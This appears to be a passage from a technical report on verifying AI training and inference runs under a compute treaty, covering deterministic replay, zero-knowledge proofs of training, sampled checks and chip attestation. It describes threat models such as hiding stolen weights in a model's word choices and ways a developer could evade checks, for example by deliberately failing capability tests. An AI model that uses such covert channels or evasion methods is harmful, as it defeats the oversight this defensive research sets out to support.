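Exact repetition adds much less overhead if the verifier uses the same type of chip and the same software as the prover. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) measured the slowdown for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. They chose deterministic versions of individual operations instead of using the software's general deterministic setting. Each training step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192.

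Most of the extra time comes from the backward pass through attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. This operation runs 23% to 82% slower in deterministic mode, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. If the overall figures held for the earlier example of five million chip-hours, determinism would add 80,000 to 410,000 chip-hours. Checking the run by repeating 300 stretches of 100 steps would take 150,000 chip-hours, so making the run repeatable could take more chip time than checking it.

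The measurements apply only to fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). Each chip processes its own share of the training examples and stores a share of the weights, which the chips exchange as needed. Exact repetition is still slow with tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications across the chips in a server. The chips then have to add up partial results in every layer. For data above 128 megabytes, Nvidia's fastest method for this was not deterministic, and the two deterministic methods had 64% and 89% less bandwidth.

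Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the better of these could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, but suggest that the chips could hide much of the delay by calculating while they communicate. They have not measured the effect on a whole training run. They propose a custom routine that always adds the chips' results in the same order. Large runs typically combine several layouts, including tensor parallelism, so the range of 1.6% to 8.2% is not yet an estimate for a frontier model.

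### When the chip makes a mistake

Exact matching removes the tolerance, so any hardware fault could lead to an accusation. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean 50 to 500 in the five-million-hour example. A verifier that repeats 3% of the run could expect to find between one and 15 of them, even if the prover is honest. The verifier can rule out faults in its own chips by repeating the stretch again, but a fault in the original run will still produce a mismatch.

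Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a bit flip or a software bug. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. If it excuses them too readily, a cheater can blame the hardware. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing on how to investigate a mismatch until both sides know the cause. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in the mismatches, since real faults should be random or match known hardware problems. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can catch a careful cheater.

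### Checking inference without an exact match

A verifier also has to check declared inference, because a prover could serve customers with a model that needs less computation than the declared one and use the spare capacity for training. Inference outputs also vary because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software draws random numbers to decide between them. These numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed.

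In one common method, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can recreate these random numbers, so any remaining disagreement must come from the scores. Karvonen and colleagues measure the disagreement as

gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the provider's token,

using the verifier's own calculation for both. The gap is zero if they chose the same token. If the verifier's token has a total of 8.31 and the provider's has 8.30, rounding could easily explain the mismatch. If the provider's has 5.30, it probably could not.

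The verifier can feed the question and the provider's answer through the model together, which gives the scores at every position in one pass. This is typically three to five times as fast as regenerating the answer, and a mismatch at one token does not affect the comparison at the next.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on A100 and H200 chips, generating about a million tokens in each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched. When they secretly reduced the precision of the weights from 16 bits to four, a common way to save computing power, the method detected it almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took a few thousand. If the provider also supplied compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. But the fingerprints show only that the model processed the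 text, which the provider could have produced some other way.

The tests became weaker when the verifier had to allow for several types of chip. For the largest model, the basic score then could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting, though it could when both sides used the same hardware and software.

### Putting a limit on what remains unexplained

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, ask how much information an attacker could hide in the remaining variation. They consider a compromised server that sends out a model's weights by encoding them in its choice of words. A verifier repeats a random sample of the server's answers and works out which tokens honest rounding could have produced at each position. If A_t is the set of acceptable tokens at position t, the attacker can hide at most

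log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|A_n|

bits in an answer of n tokens without choosing a token outside the sets. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes one bit.

In the experiments, only about 2% of positions left a real choice of token. If each of these positions had two options, a 1,000-token answer could hide 20 bits. Without the check, each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 could carry 17 bits, so the whole answer could hide 17,000 bits.

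Rinberg and colleagues tested four models on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the information unexplained, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. A treaty verifier could use the same calculation to limit what a data centre passes to an undeclared site in the form of ordinary answers. The verifier would need a copy of the model and trustworthy logs, and the limit assumes that data can't leave the building any other way. An attacker might also find prompts that leave more choices open.

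False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their list of contributions. At 1% per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would trigger about five alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. When they raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' rule classed as dangerous, nearly every stream of 250 honest answers triggered one. Combining the evidence from many answers eliminated false alarms in their tests but missed some very slow leaks.

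### Which methods need exact repetition

A verifier needs exact repetition whenever it compares a hash of its own result with a hash the prover committed to earlier, as in Verde's dispute resolution and in designs that match a repeated computation against hashes of network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' zero-knowledge design also requires exact repetition, because the prover must regenerate the values behind its commitments. Exact repetition is unnecessary when a hash is used only to check whether the prover has handed over the original file, as with Shavit's chip snapshots.

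An approximate match is enough for the memorisation test, for re-execution that compares weights or gradients, and for repeating inference with a known seed. These methods all need a threshold based on honest runs, and the verifier must reset it when the chips or software change. The tolerance matters less for a compute limit than for a rule about what a model may learn, unless it makes a whole run easy to fake.

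Developers have to decide before a run starts whether it will be exactly repeatable, because if the chips add numbers in an unrecorded order, the verifier can only check the run approximately.

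## How far can zero-knowledge proofs certify training?

The verifier needs the weights and the data to repeat a stretch of training. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could keep both secret. The prover would turn the computation into equations, commit to the secret numbers in them, and answer random questions that it would be very unlikely to answer correctly if any of the equations were false.

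In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out what such a proof has to establish. The prover has committed to a dataset and a model, and it proves that a specified training algorithm, run on that dataset, produces that model. The proof system needs three properties:

- completeness: an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier;
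- soundness: a prover with a false claim fails, except with negligible probability;
- zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

A proof is zero-knowledge if a program that knows none of the secrets can write a fake record of the exchange between prover and verifier that no practical test can tell from a real one. The verifier therefore cannot have learned anything about the secrets from the real exchange. The program can fake the record because it chooses the verifier's questions first and then makes up answers to fit, whereas a real prover has to commit before it sees the questions.

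### Turning a computation into equations

The equations use whole-number arithmetic in a finite field, where each addition or multiplication keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number p. If p is 101, then 60 + 50 = 9. Real systems use much larger primes, often around 2^255. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a verifier that compares them at a random point will almost certainly detect the difference.

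Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product without repeating it. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last number is 51. The verifier picks a random column of numbers, r = (2, 5), and calculates, with p = 101:

B × r = (40, 54)

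A × (B × r) = (148, 336), with remainders (47, 33)

claimed product × r = (148, 341), with remainders (47, 38)

The results differ, so the claim is false. The prover would have escaped detection only if the second number in r had been 0, a chance of one in 101. With a prime near 2^255, the chance is negligible. The check also saves work, since multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications and the check takes 300 million.

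### Sumcheck

In the toy example, the verifier can see the matrices. To keep them secret, the prover has to reduce the check to a few numbers that it can prove correct from its commitments.

The verifier therefore also picks random weights for the rows, say 3 and 4. Combining the rows of A with these weights gives (15, 22), and B × r is still (40, 54). If the product is correct, combining all its entries with both sets of weights must give

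15 × 40 + 22 × 54 = 1,788.

The verifier now has to check one sum instead of a whole matrix. For matrices of realistic size, the sum has thousands of terms, and a method called sumcheck lets the verifier check it without adding them up.

The prover first writes each pair of numbers as a straight line: a(X) = 15 + 7X and b(X) = 40 + 14X. Setting X to 0 gives the first number of each pair, and setting it to 1 gives the second. The prover then sends the product of the two lines:

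g(X) = 600 + 490X + 98X².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1,788. It then picks a random value, say X = 10, and asks for a(10) and b(10), which are 85 and 180. Their product is 15,300, which matches g(10). (The protocol takes remainders throughout, but the full numbers are easier to follow.) A prover that lied about the sum would have to send a different g, and two different quadratic polynomials agree at at most two points.

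A longer list becomes a polynomial in several variables, and each round of sumcheck removes one variable. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs the value of each secret polynomial at one random point. A polynomial commitment lets the prover supply that value and prove that it comes from the polynomial committed to earlier. Random masks prevent these messages from revealing anything about the matrices. In practice, the prover derives the challenges by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the verifier does not need to be online.

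### Lookup tables and chaining

Neural networks also use functions, such as exponentials, that cannot be written directly as additions and multiplications. For these, both sides agree on a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair in its secret calculation appears in the table.

A random number first merges each pair into a single number. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the merged secret pairs, t₁, t₂ and so on the merged table entries, and m_j the number of times the calculation uses entry j. For a random β, the prover shows that

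Σ 1/(β + s_i) = Σ m_j/(β + t_j).

A secret pair that is not in the table adds a term to the left side that nothing on the right can match, so the equation fails for almost every β. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tables with 65,536 entries. One table of that size cannot cover the range of inputs to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, so *zkLoRA* splits each input into five digits, looks up each digit in its own table and multiplies the results.

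The prover still has to connect these separate checks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this for a forward pass, working backwards from the output. At each layer, sumcheck turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its weights and another about its input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats until it reaches the data. A proof of training adds equations for the backward pass and the optimiser step. Each training step has to start from the committed weights that the previous one produced.

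If the prover collected a separate proof for every training step, a long run would produce a very large number of proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that avoids this by making each new proof also certify that the previous proof was valid. The last proof then covers the whole run, and its size does not depend on the number of steps.

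### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues started with logistic regression, a simple model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum. Their dataset had 262,144 records and took up 4 gigabytes. Training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data. The prover could reuse those checks for another model. In the summary *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024), one of the researchers, puts the overhead at about 4,000 times and calls the work "only a first step".

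Also in 2023, Sun, Bai and colleagues turned to neural networks in *zkDL*. They tested an image-recognition network that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Their prover commits to the sign and absolute value of every input to ReLU. This separates the layers and steps from one another, so the prover can combine the same operation from many steps and prove them all at once. With 64 images per step, proving everything in sequence took 49 seconds per step, and combining 16 or more steps cut this to under a second. The prover has to keep the checkpoints for all the steps it combines.

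Kaizen handles VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about as many parameters, but needs far longer for each step. The 2024 preprint reported 22 minutes per step with 16 images, and Liang and colleagues quote a later figure of about 15 minutes. These times are not directly comparable because VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many places in an image, and Kaizen does extra work to merge all the steps into one proof.

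Liao and colleagues' system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves the fine-tuning of language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It covers LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. In the tests, each training step used a single example.

| System | Model | Parameters | Making the proof | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg et al. (2023) | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 70 minutes for the whole run | 27 seconds |
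| zkDL (2023) | Image recognition, fully connected | 10 million | 0.9 seconds per step | 0.2 seconds per step |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image recognition, VGG-11 | 10 million | 15 minutes per step, plus 4 for commitments | 0.1 seconds for the whole run |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | Language model, OPT-13B | 13 billion | 4 minutes per step, plus 9 for commitments | 4 seconds per step |

For the largest model in the table, the proof and commitments together take 803 seconds per example on one A100 chip. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, one at a time, would therefore need 465 chip-days of proving. That is a lot of computation, but the prover could work on many steps in parallel, so a company with a few hundred chips could finish in a day or two.

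Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow to certify pre-training. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier case make about 7.3 billion training examples of 2,048 tokens each. At 803 seconds per example, the proofs would take 1.6 billion chip-hours, over 300 times the five million needed for the training itself. Even this estimate assumes that proofs take no longer for a model with 100 billion parameters than for one with 13 billion, and no longer for training all the weights than for training LoRA's small matrices.

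Larger batches might make proving more efficient, since Sun and colleagues' proving time hardly changed when they went from 16 to 64 images per step. But even with a tenfold reduction, the proof would need more than 30 times the resources of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose checking a sample of a frontier run instead of proving all of it.

### Exact equations and rounded numbers

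AI chips calculate with floating-point numbers and round constantly, while arithmetic in a finite field uses only whole numbers and involves no rounding. Most systems therefore convert everything to fixed-point numbers. Sun and colleagues multiply each value by 65,536 and round the result to a whole number, so 0.1 becomes 6,554.

Multiplication then causes a problem. The square of 6,554 is 42,954,916, which the prover has to divide by 65,536 to get back to the original scale. The rounded-down answer is 655, but division in a finite field does not round and would give an unrelated number. One way round this is for the prover to supply the quotient and the remainder and prove that

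42,954,916 = 655 × 65,536 + 28,836,

and that the remainder lies between 0 and 65,535. Garg and colleagues identify these corrections, which follow every multiplication, as a major source of overhead.

Without the range checks, the prover could cheat. In a field with p = 101, the numbers 49 and 150 are the same, so a prover could push a value past the limit to make a false equation hold. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps in their soundness, and adds checks against this kind of overflow. A treaty verifier would therefore have to examine the proof software as carefully as the proofs.

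Because of the conversion, the proof also certifies a slightly different computation from the one the chips normally run. The differences grow with each step, so a developer who trains in floating point cannot expect a fixed-point proof to reach the same weights. The developer could instead train in fixed point from the start. Melissaris and colleagues did this for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and stayed within 1% of the usual accuracy. But AI chips get their speed from floating-point hardware. When Garg and colleagues ran their one-second training run in a finite field, without making any proof, it took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor.

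Proving the floating-point operations themselves, including their rounding, is possible but adds equations. The prover and verifier would also have to make the run exactly repeatable. Melissaris and colleagues point out that otherwise there is no single correct calculation to check against.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) takes a different approach. Its proofs use complex numbers instead of a finite field, and both the prover and the verifier may round. The verifier accepts a result within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact answer and almost always rejects one further away than a larger distance Δ. It may accept or reject a result between those distances.

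Every check now needs a tolerance, and a cheating prover could use each one to make a large error look a little smaller. Das and colleagues set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check on the input, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every stage. They also keep all the random challenges on a circle of radius 1 in the complex plane, where they can bound how errors grow. The protocol has a zero-knowledge version.

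For AI training, this could remove the need to convert to fixed point, but the result is theoretical and comes without timings. It covers calculations made of additions and multiplications, so exponentials would need an approximation. The number of digits the analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the calculation, whereas the 16-bit formats common in AI hold only two to four significant digits. Over a long run, honest results can also drift too far from the exact answer to fall within any useful tolerance. The method therefore looks better suited to short stretches of training than to a whole run.

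### Testing the finished model instead

A step-by-step proof doesn't rule out manipulation, which is a reason beyond computational overhead to look for alternatives. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a prover can choose the random seed to bias the model and then truthfully prove that it followed the algorithm. Training transcripts have the same weakness.

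Tan and colleagues prove that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for its data. The size of this proof does not depend on the number of training steps. But the method works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where any local optimum is also a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the method does not cover it.

zkLLMPoT (Liang et al., October 2026) applies to language models and also leaves the training steps out of its proof. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text, but chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then runs the model on those texts and proves the resulting score without revealing the weights. The proof covers a single forward pass, with no backward pass or optimiser step, however long the training lasted.

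For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a test of 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on an A100. For 13 billion parameters it took 131 seconds. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes about two minutes per billion parameters.

These timings cover the main operations, not a complete audit of a real model. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results, some of which they estimated from measurements at other sizes. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so a verifier would still need evidence that this copy behaves like the model the developer uses.

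How useful such a test is depends on what the ban forbids. If it barred approved models from exceeding a certain score on a dangerous task, an inspector could require proof of the score without seeing the weights. If it barred training on particular documents, the inspector could measure how well the model predicts them, much as in the memorisation test. Unusually accurate predictions would be grounds for suspicion but would not prove that the model was trained on the documents, and ordinary accuracy would not rule it out.

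The test could not verify compliance with a compute limit, because the score does not show how many operations were used to train the model. It also could not detect a model that the developer never committed to. A developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one, unless it had to prove that its customers' answers came from the committed weights.

Another problem is that Liang and colleagues designed the test to catch developers who exaggerate what their models can do, while a developer under a ban would want its model to look weak. Failing a test on purpose is easy. The auditor announces the type of test before the developer commits, so the developer could train the model to do badly on it. A high score would therefore be better evidence of a violation than a low score would be of compliance. The developer also sees the test texts, so the auditor would need new ones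 for the next model and might have to hand over dangerous material.

### What the proved statement discloses

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's secret inputs, but the verifier still sees the statement being proved, which can include details of the model and its training. In Garg and colleagues' system, the verifier receives the model's architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. Sun and colleagues assume that both sides agree on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimiser and the learning rates. In Liang and colleagues' system, the architecture is public, but the training settings can stay secret.

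These details include some of the know-how that developers most want to protect. They also let anyone with the statement estimate the total compute, because the architecture gives the number of parameters, and the number of steps multiplied by the batch size gives the amount of training data. A verifier needs this information to enforce a compute limit, but competitors would also want it.

Some proofs of inference can hide the model's architecture. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that this usually makes the proof more complex and rules out shortcuts that depend on a known structure. A prover could also try to keep the model's size secret and prove only that total compute stayed below the limit, but the systems described here were not built to prove this.

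Timing can leak as well. If the prover sends a commitment after every step, the verifier can see when the run started and how fast it is going. Sending one commitment at the end reveals less but, as with transcripts, is weaker evidence. A proof about a declared run, however complete, also doesn't show that there were no undeclared runs.

By late 2026, zero-knowledge proofs of training had reached the second stage of maturity, laboratory demonstration. Garg and colleagues proved a complete training run, but only for a model with about 1,000 parameters. For language models with billions of parameters, researchers have measured proofs only for single fine-tuning steps and the main operations of a forward pass. Proofs with approximate arithmetic are still at the first stage, a design on paper.

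## Could zero-knowledge checks cover a frontier-scale training run?

Shavit wrote in 2023 that zero-knowledge methods could not efficiently handle long sequences of weight updates on models with billions of parameters. In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that generating the proofs takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the original work, and noted that the proofs do not hide the model's architecture. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that these objections apply to existing systems that try to prove everything, and that proofs of randomly chosen parts of the run could be enough for a verifier.

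### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

The figure is a rough estimate for inference, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote it as an overhead for training. Baker and colleagues based it on a system that took 803 seconds to prove one inference pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The same type of chip normally generates 668 tokens per second with that model. If each proof covers a single token, the overhead is 803 × 668, or about 536,000 times.

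But one proof can cover many tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of proof costs, describes newer systems that cover a whole generated text with a single proof. A training step also processes all the tokens of a text together. This is why the earlier estimate for pre-training, which used proofs of whole training examples, came to just over 300 times the cost of the run. That is still far too expensive, so the case for sampling holds with either figure.

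Sampling is an older idea. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, in which a company that trains models for customers proves only randomly chosen training iterations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to do this for frontier pre-training, prove the floating-point calculations the chips actually perform, and compare the results with an outside record of network traffic.

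### From commitment to proof

The prover first has to make the run exactly repeatable. It then writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step, which lists the model's layers, the number formats, the order of additions, the optimiser and the rule for choosing each batch of data. The specification stays private. Before training, the prover publishes only a combined hash,

h = H(H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(W₀)),

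where R is the root of a Merkle tree, W₀ stands for the starting weights and ∘ means joining end to end.

The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. Without this "genesis proof", the hash would record only what the prover said it would do.

During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step. The prover publishes these hashes in a chain, with each entry depending on the one before. Devices on the cables between servers also hash the traffic.

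Before the chain is closed, the verifier commits to a secret random number that determines which steps, layers and values the prover must prove. The verifier reveals the number only after the chain is closed, so the prover cannot predict the selection. The commitment prevents the verifier from changing the selection later.

To answer a challenge, the prover loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the results into a public checking program. The program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves it ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The program checks the results against the committed hashes and recalculates a random sample of the results.

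Suppose one server multiplies the inputs (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4) and sends the result, 11, to another server. The prover shows that the committed inputs and weights contain these numbers. The program calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, then checks that 11 appears both in the committed output and at the right place in the message that the network device hashed. The verifier sees the hashes and that the check passed, but none of the five numbers.

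The random-vector check for matrix products, described earlier, would reject honest results when numbers are rounded, because its two sides add the numbers in different orders and so round differently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have the program recalculate 4,605 random entries of each product, with the same rounding as the chip. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. They estimate that checking every entry would take 1,024 chips more than 170 years per training step.

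### Why the verifier needs its own record of the traffic

The prover supplies every hash in this design apart from the network record. A dishonest prover could train something else on the monitored cluster and either invent hashes that fit together or do the declared run on other machines. The proofs would still pass, because they show only that the published values are consistent with one another.

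The traffic record ties those values to a particular cluster. Servers that train a model together must exchange data at every step, and in an exactly repeatable run the inputs to a step determine every message. The prover can therefore regenerate the messages and prove that they match the hashes from the network devices. A cluster training a different model would have sent different messages.

The device could be a passive network tap that the verifier owns, or a network card with signed firmware. The card would be easier to install in existing clusters but offers less protection against an opponent that can tamper with firmware or supply chains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use the card only until taps are ready. Both options need a fixed format for the data on the cable. Nvidia's communication software does not have one, and its data layout changes with the settings, so matching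 the traffic to the calculation is an unsolved engineering problem.

### What is measured and what is projected

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, with a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability | 1.6–8.2% of the budget | Measured with 7 billion parameters on eight chips, then applied to the larger model |
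| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an improved routine; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% (81 terabytes) | Calculated from the size of the model |
| Proving sampled parts | 0.33% ($326,000) | Projected |
| Total | About 2–10% | Mostly projected |

The total leaves out the extra cost of making tensor parallelism repeatable.

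The storage figure looks modest because it covers only 100 steps of the run. Those steps take six minutes at 3.6 seconds each, the pace in the earlier example of a million steps in six weeks. The verifier would have to announce its challenges within that time, and the prover would have to set aside the data for the chosen steps before deleting the rest. Keeping the weights from all million steps would take 810 petabytes. The prover could instead keep occasional checkpoints and replay the steps in between, as with a training transcript.

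According to the projections, proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost about $14,000. This assumes that each chip can prove a million equations per second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. The chips would also have to be free of other work. In tests of their own proof system, Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70-fold when other users shared the chip.

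A bigger problem is that the $14,000 covers a batch of only 2,048 tokens, while large runs process millions of tokens per step. Each number in a gradient is a sum of contributions from the whole batch, so recalculating it takes longer as the batch grows. With 15 million tokens per step, the same cost model gives roughly $3 million for a complete proof. Sampling within the batch might avoid much of the increase.

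Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and purpose-built verification chips in six to ten years. But their schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems at once. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in zero knowledge. Nobody has yet done this in the training chips' own floating-point arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters. If that turns out to be impossible, the protocol will need a new design, so the 36 months are better read as a target than a forecast.

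### What sampling misses

If 100 of a run's 1,000,000 steps break the rules, the verifier needs about 30,000 random challenges for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. This follows from the earlier sampling formula, since the chance that every challenge misses is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. If each challenge required a complete proof at $14,000, the total cost would be $420 million, over four times the training budget.

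The verifier can lower the cost by requesting proofs of single operations, at about $12 each, or $360,000 for 30,000. But such a proof exposes a bad step only if it covers the part that went wrong. For example, if the prover trains on documents outside the committed dataset, every multiplication can still be correct, and only a check of the step's input would reveal the violation.

The $326,000 in the table pays for a mixture of challenges over a run of 100,000 steps: 10,000 proofs of single operations, 500 of one layer, 100 of six-layer chains and ten of complete steps. If 1% of the steps were bad, the ten complete proofs would have only about a 10% chance of including a bad step, so most of the protection would have to come from the cheaper checks.

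Isolated violations are very hard to catch. With 1,000 challenges, a single bad step among a million has a 0.1% chance of being selected. As with transcripts, this matters much more for a ban on certain training data than for a compute limit, because 100 steps of 15 million tokens each are only 0.01% of the run but could contain 1.5 billion tokens of forbidden text.

Proving every step would remove this gap, but at $14,000 per step, a million proofs would cost $14 billion.

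### A running cap on compute

The prover can also commit to a limit before training and have every later proof check it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this an "ex-ante attestation". For a limit on compute, each proof carries a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

and is valid only if F(t) is no higher than the cap.

In the earlier example of a million steps and 9 × 10^24 operations, each step takes 9 × 10^18 operations. Under a cap of 10^25, the prover could not produce a valid proof for any step after step 1,111,111. The extra check is one addition and one comparison, so it adds almost no computation.

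A prover could still try to do more computation than it declares, but large violations are relatively easy to detect:

- If the model is wider than declared, its committed weights have the wrong shape, and opening one of them reveals this. Extra layers break the match between the committed results and the specification.
- If the run has more steps than declared, the network devices record more exchanges than the published chain contains.
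- If the prover trains on more data than declared, some of the sampled inputs will be missing from the committed dataset.

For the last case, let α be the ratio of actual to declared data. The chance that Q random checks all miss the extra data is α^−Q. Detecting it with 99% probability takes seven checks if the prover doubles the data and 49 if it adds 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to enforce a compute cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000, while 500 to 1,000 complete proofs of random steps would cost $7 million to $14 million. These figures also assume the small batch, but the difference makes compute limits the most promising use of the design.

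The count does not yet include proof of where the starting weights came from, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave to a later version. Until then, a prover could split one long run into several short ones, as in Shavit's example, and restart the count each time. As before, the remedy is to require random starting weights.

The prover could also attest that the run includes no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flags no more than a given share of the training data. Breaking these promises may leave fewer traces than using extra compute, so the verifier would have to sample more densely.

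### What the design leaves out

The basic design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The router's choices depend on the data, so the specification cannot fix them in advance. The prover would have to commit to them at every step and prove that the router made them.

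Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, since the model writes its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the prover commit to the random seeds, so it can prove which rollouts the model would have produced. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a simple program can score the answers. If a second AI model does the scoring, the prover also needs evidence of how that model was trained.

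Runs that span several data centres are difficult to verify because the verifier needs a device on each link between them, and different parties may control those links. Inside a server, the chips exchange data over fast links that the network devices cannot monitor. Large runs usually use tensor parallelism across these chips, so the devices would miss part of every training step. Protected hardware on the chips might do the hashing, but current chips lack the necessary interface and speed.

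Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with dense pre-training because it is the simplest case. They add that pre-training takes the largest share of training compute and that every later stage builds on it. But much pre-training is no longer dense. Of their three examples of large models, only Llama 3.1, from 2024, is dense, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixtures of experts. They also say that training across several sites is increasingly common. The basic design would therefore fully cover few, if any, current frontier runs.

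Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an algebraic shortcut for rounded matrix products could reduce the computation needed for proofs by a factor of 10 to 100. In November 2026, Das and colleagues took a theoretical step in that direction with their proofs with approximate arithmetic.

### What the verifier and the public would learn

The verifier never sees the weights, the data, the gradients or the specification. This answers Baker and colleagues' objection that zero-knowledge proofs expose the architecture, but the length of the hash chain still reveals the number of layers. The public record also includes the number of steps and the training schedule, and hashes published during the run reveal its timing to everyone.

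The running total for a compute cap reveals the number of operations per step. A competitor could use that number to calculate the product of the model's size and the batch size, but not either one separately. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that regulators already receive information about a model's scale. However, a developer may be willing to tell a regulator things it would not publish.

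The network devices use a secret key to protect their hashes against guessing. The prover's side holds both the devices and this key, but the security analysis does not cover a device that is compromised or colludes with the prover. The privacy analysis covers only proofs made one after another in a single audit, not several audits at once.

As of December 2026, the design is at the first stage of maturity, a design on paper. Its best-tested component is exact repeatability.

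## Can chips attest to what they ran?

A zero-knowledge proof does not require the verifier to trust the prover's chips, but it takes a great deal of extra computation. A chip that could sign a trustworthy statement about its own work would need far less. Cloud companies already rent out machines that sign statements about the software they have loaded, for customers who want to hide their data from the cloud operator. A treaty verifier would use the same technology to check on the machine's owner.

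### How a chip proves its identity

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. Early TEEs protected single programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. One server can run many virtual machines, and the software that manages them, the hypervisor, can normally read their memory. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

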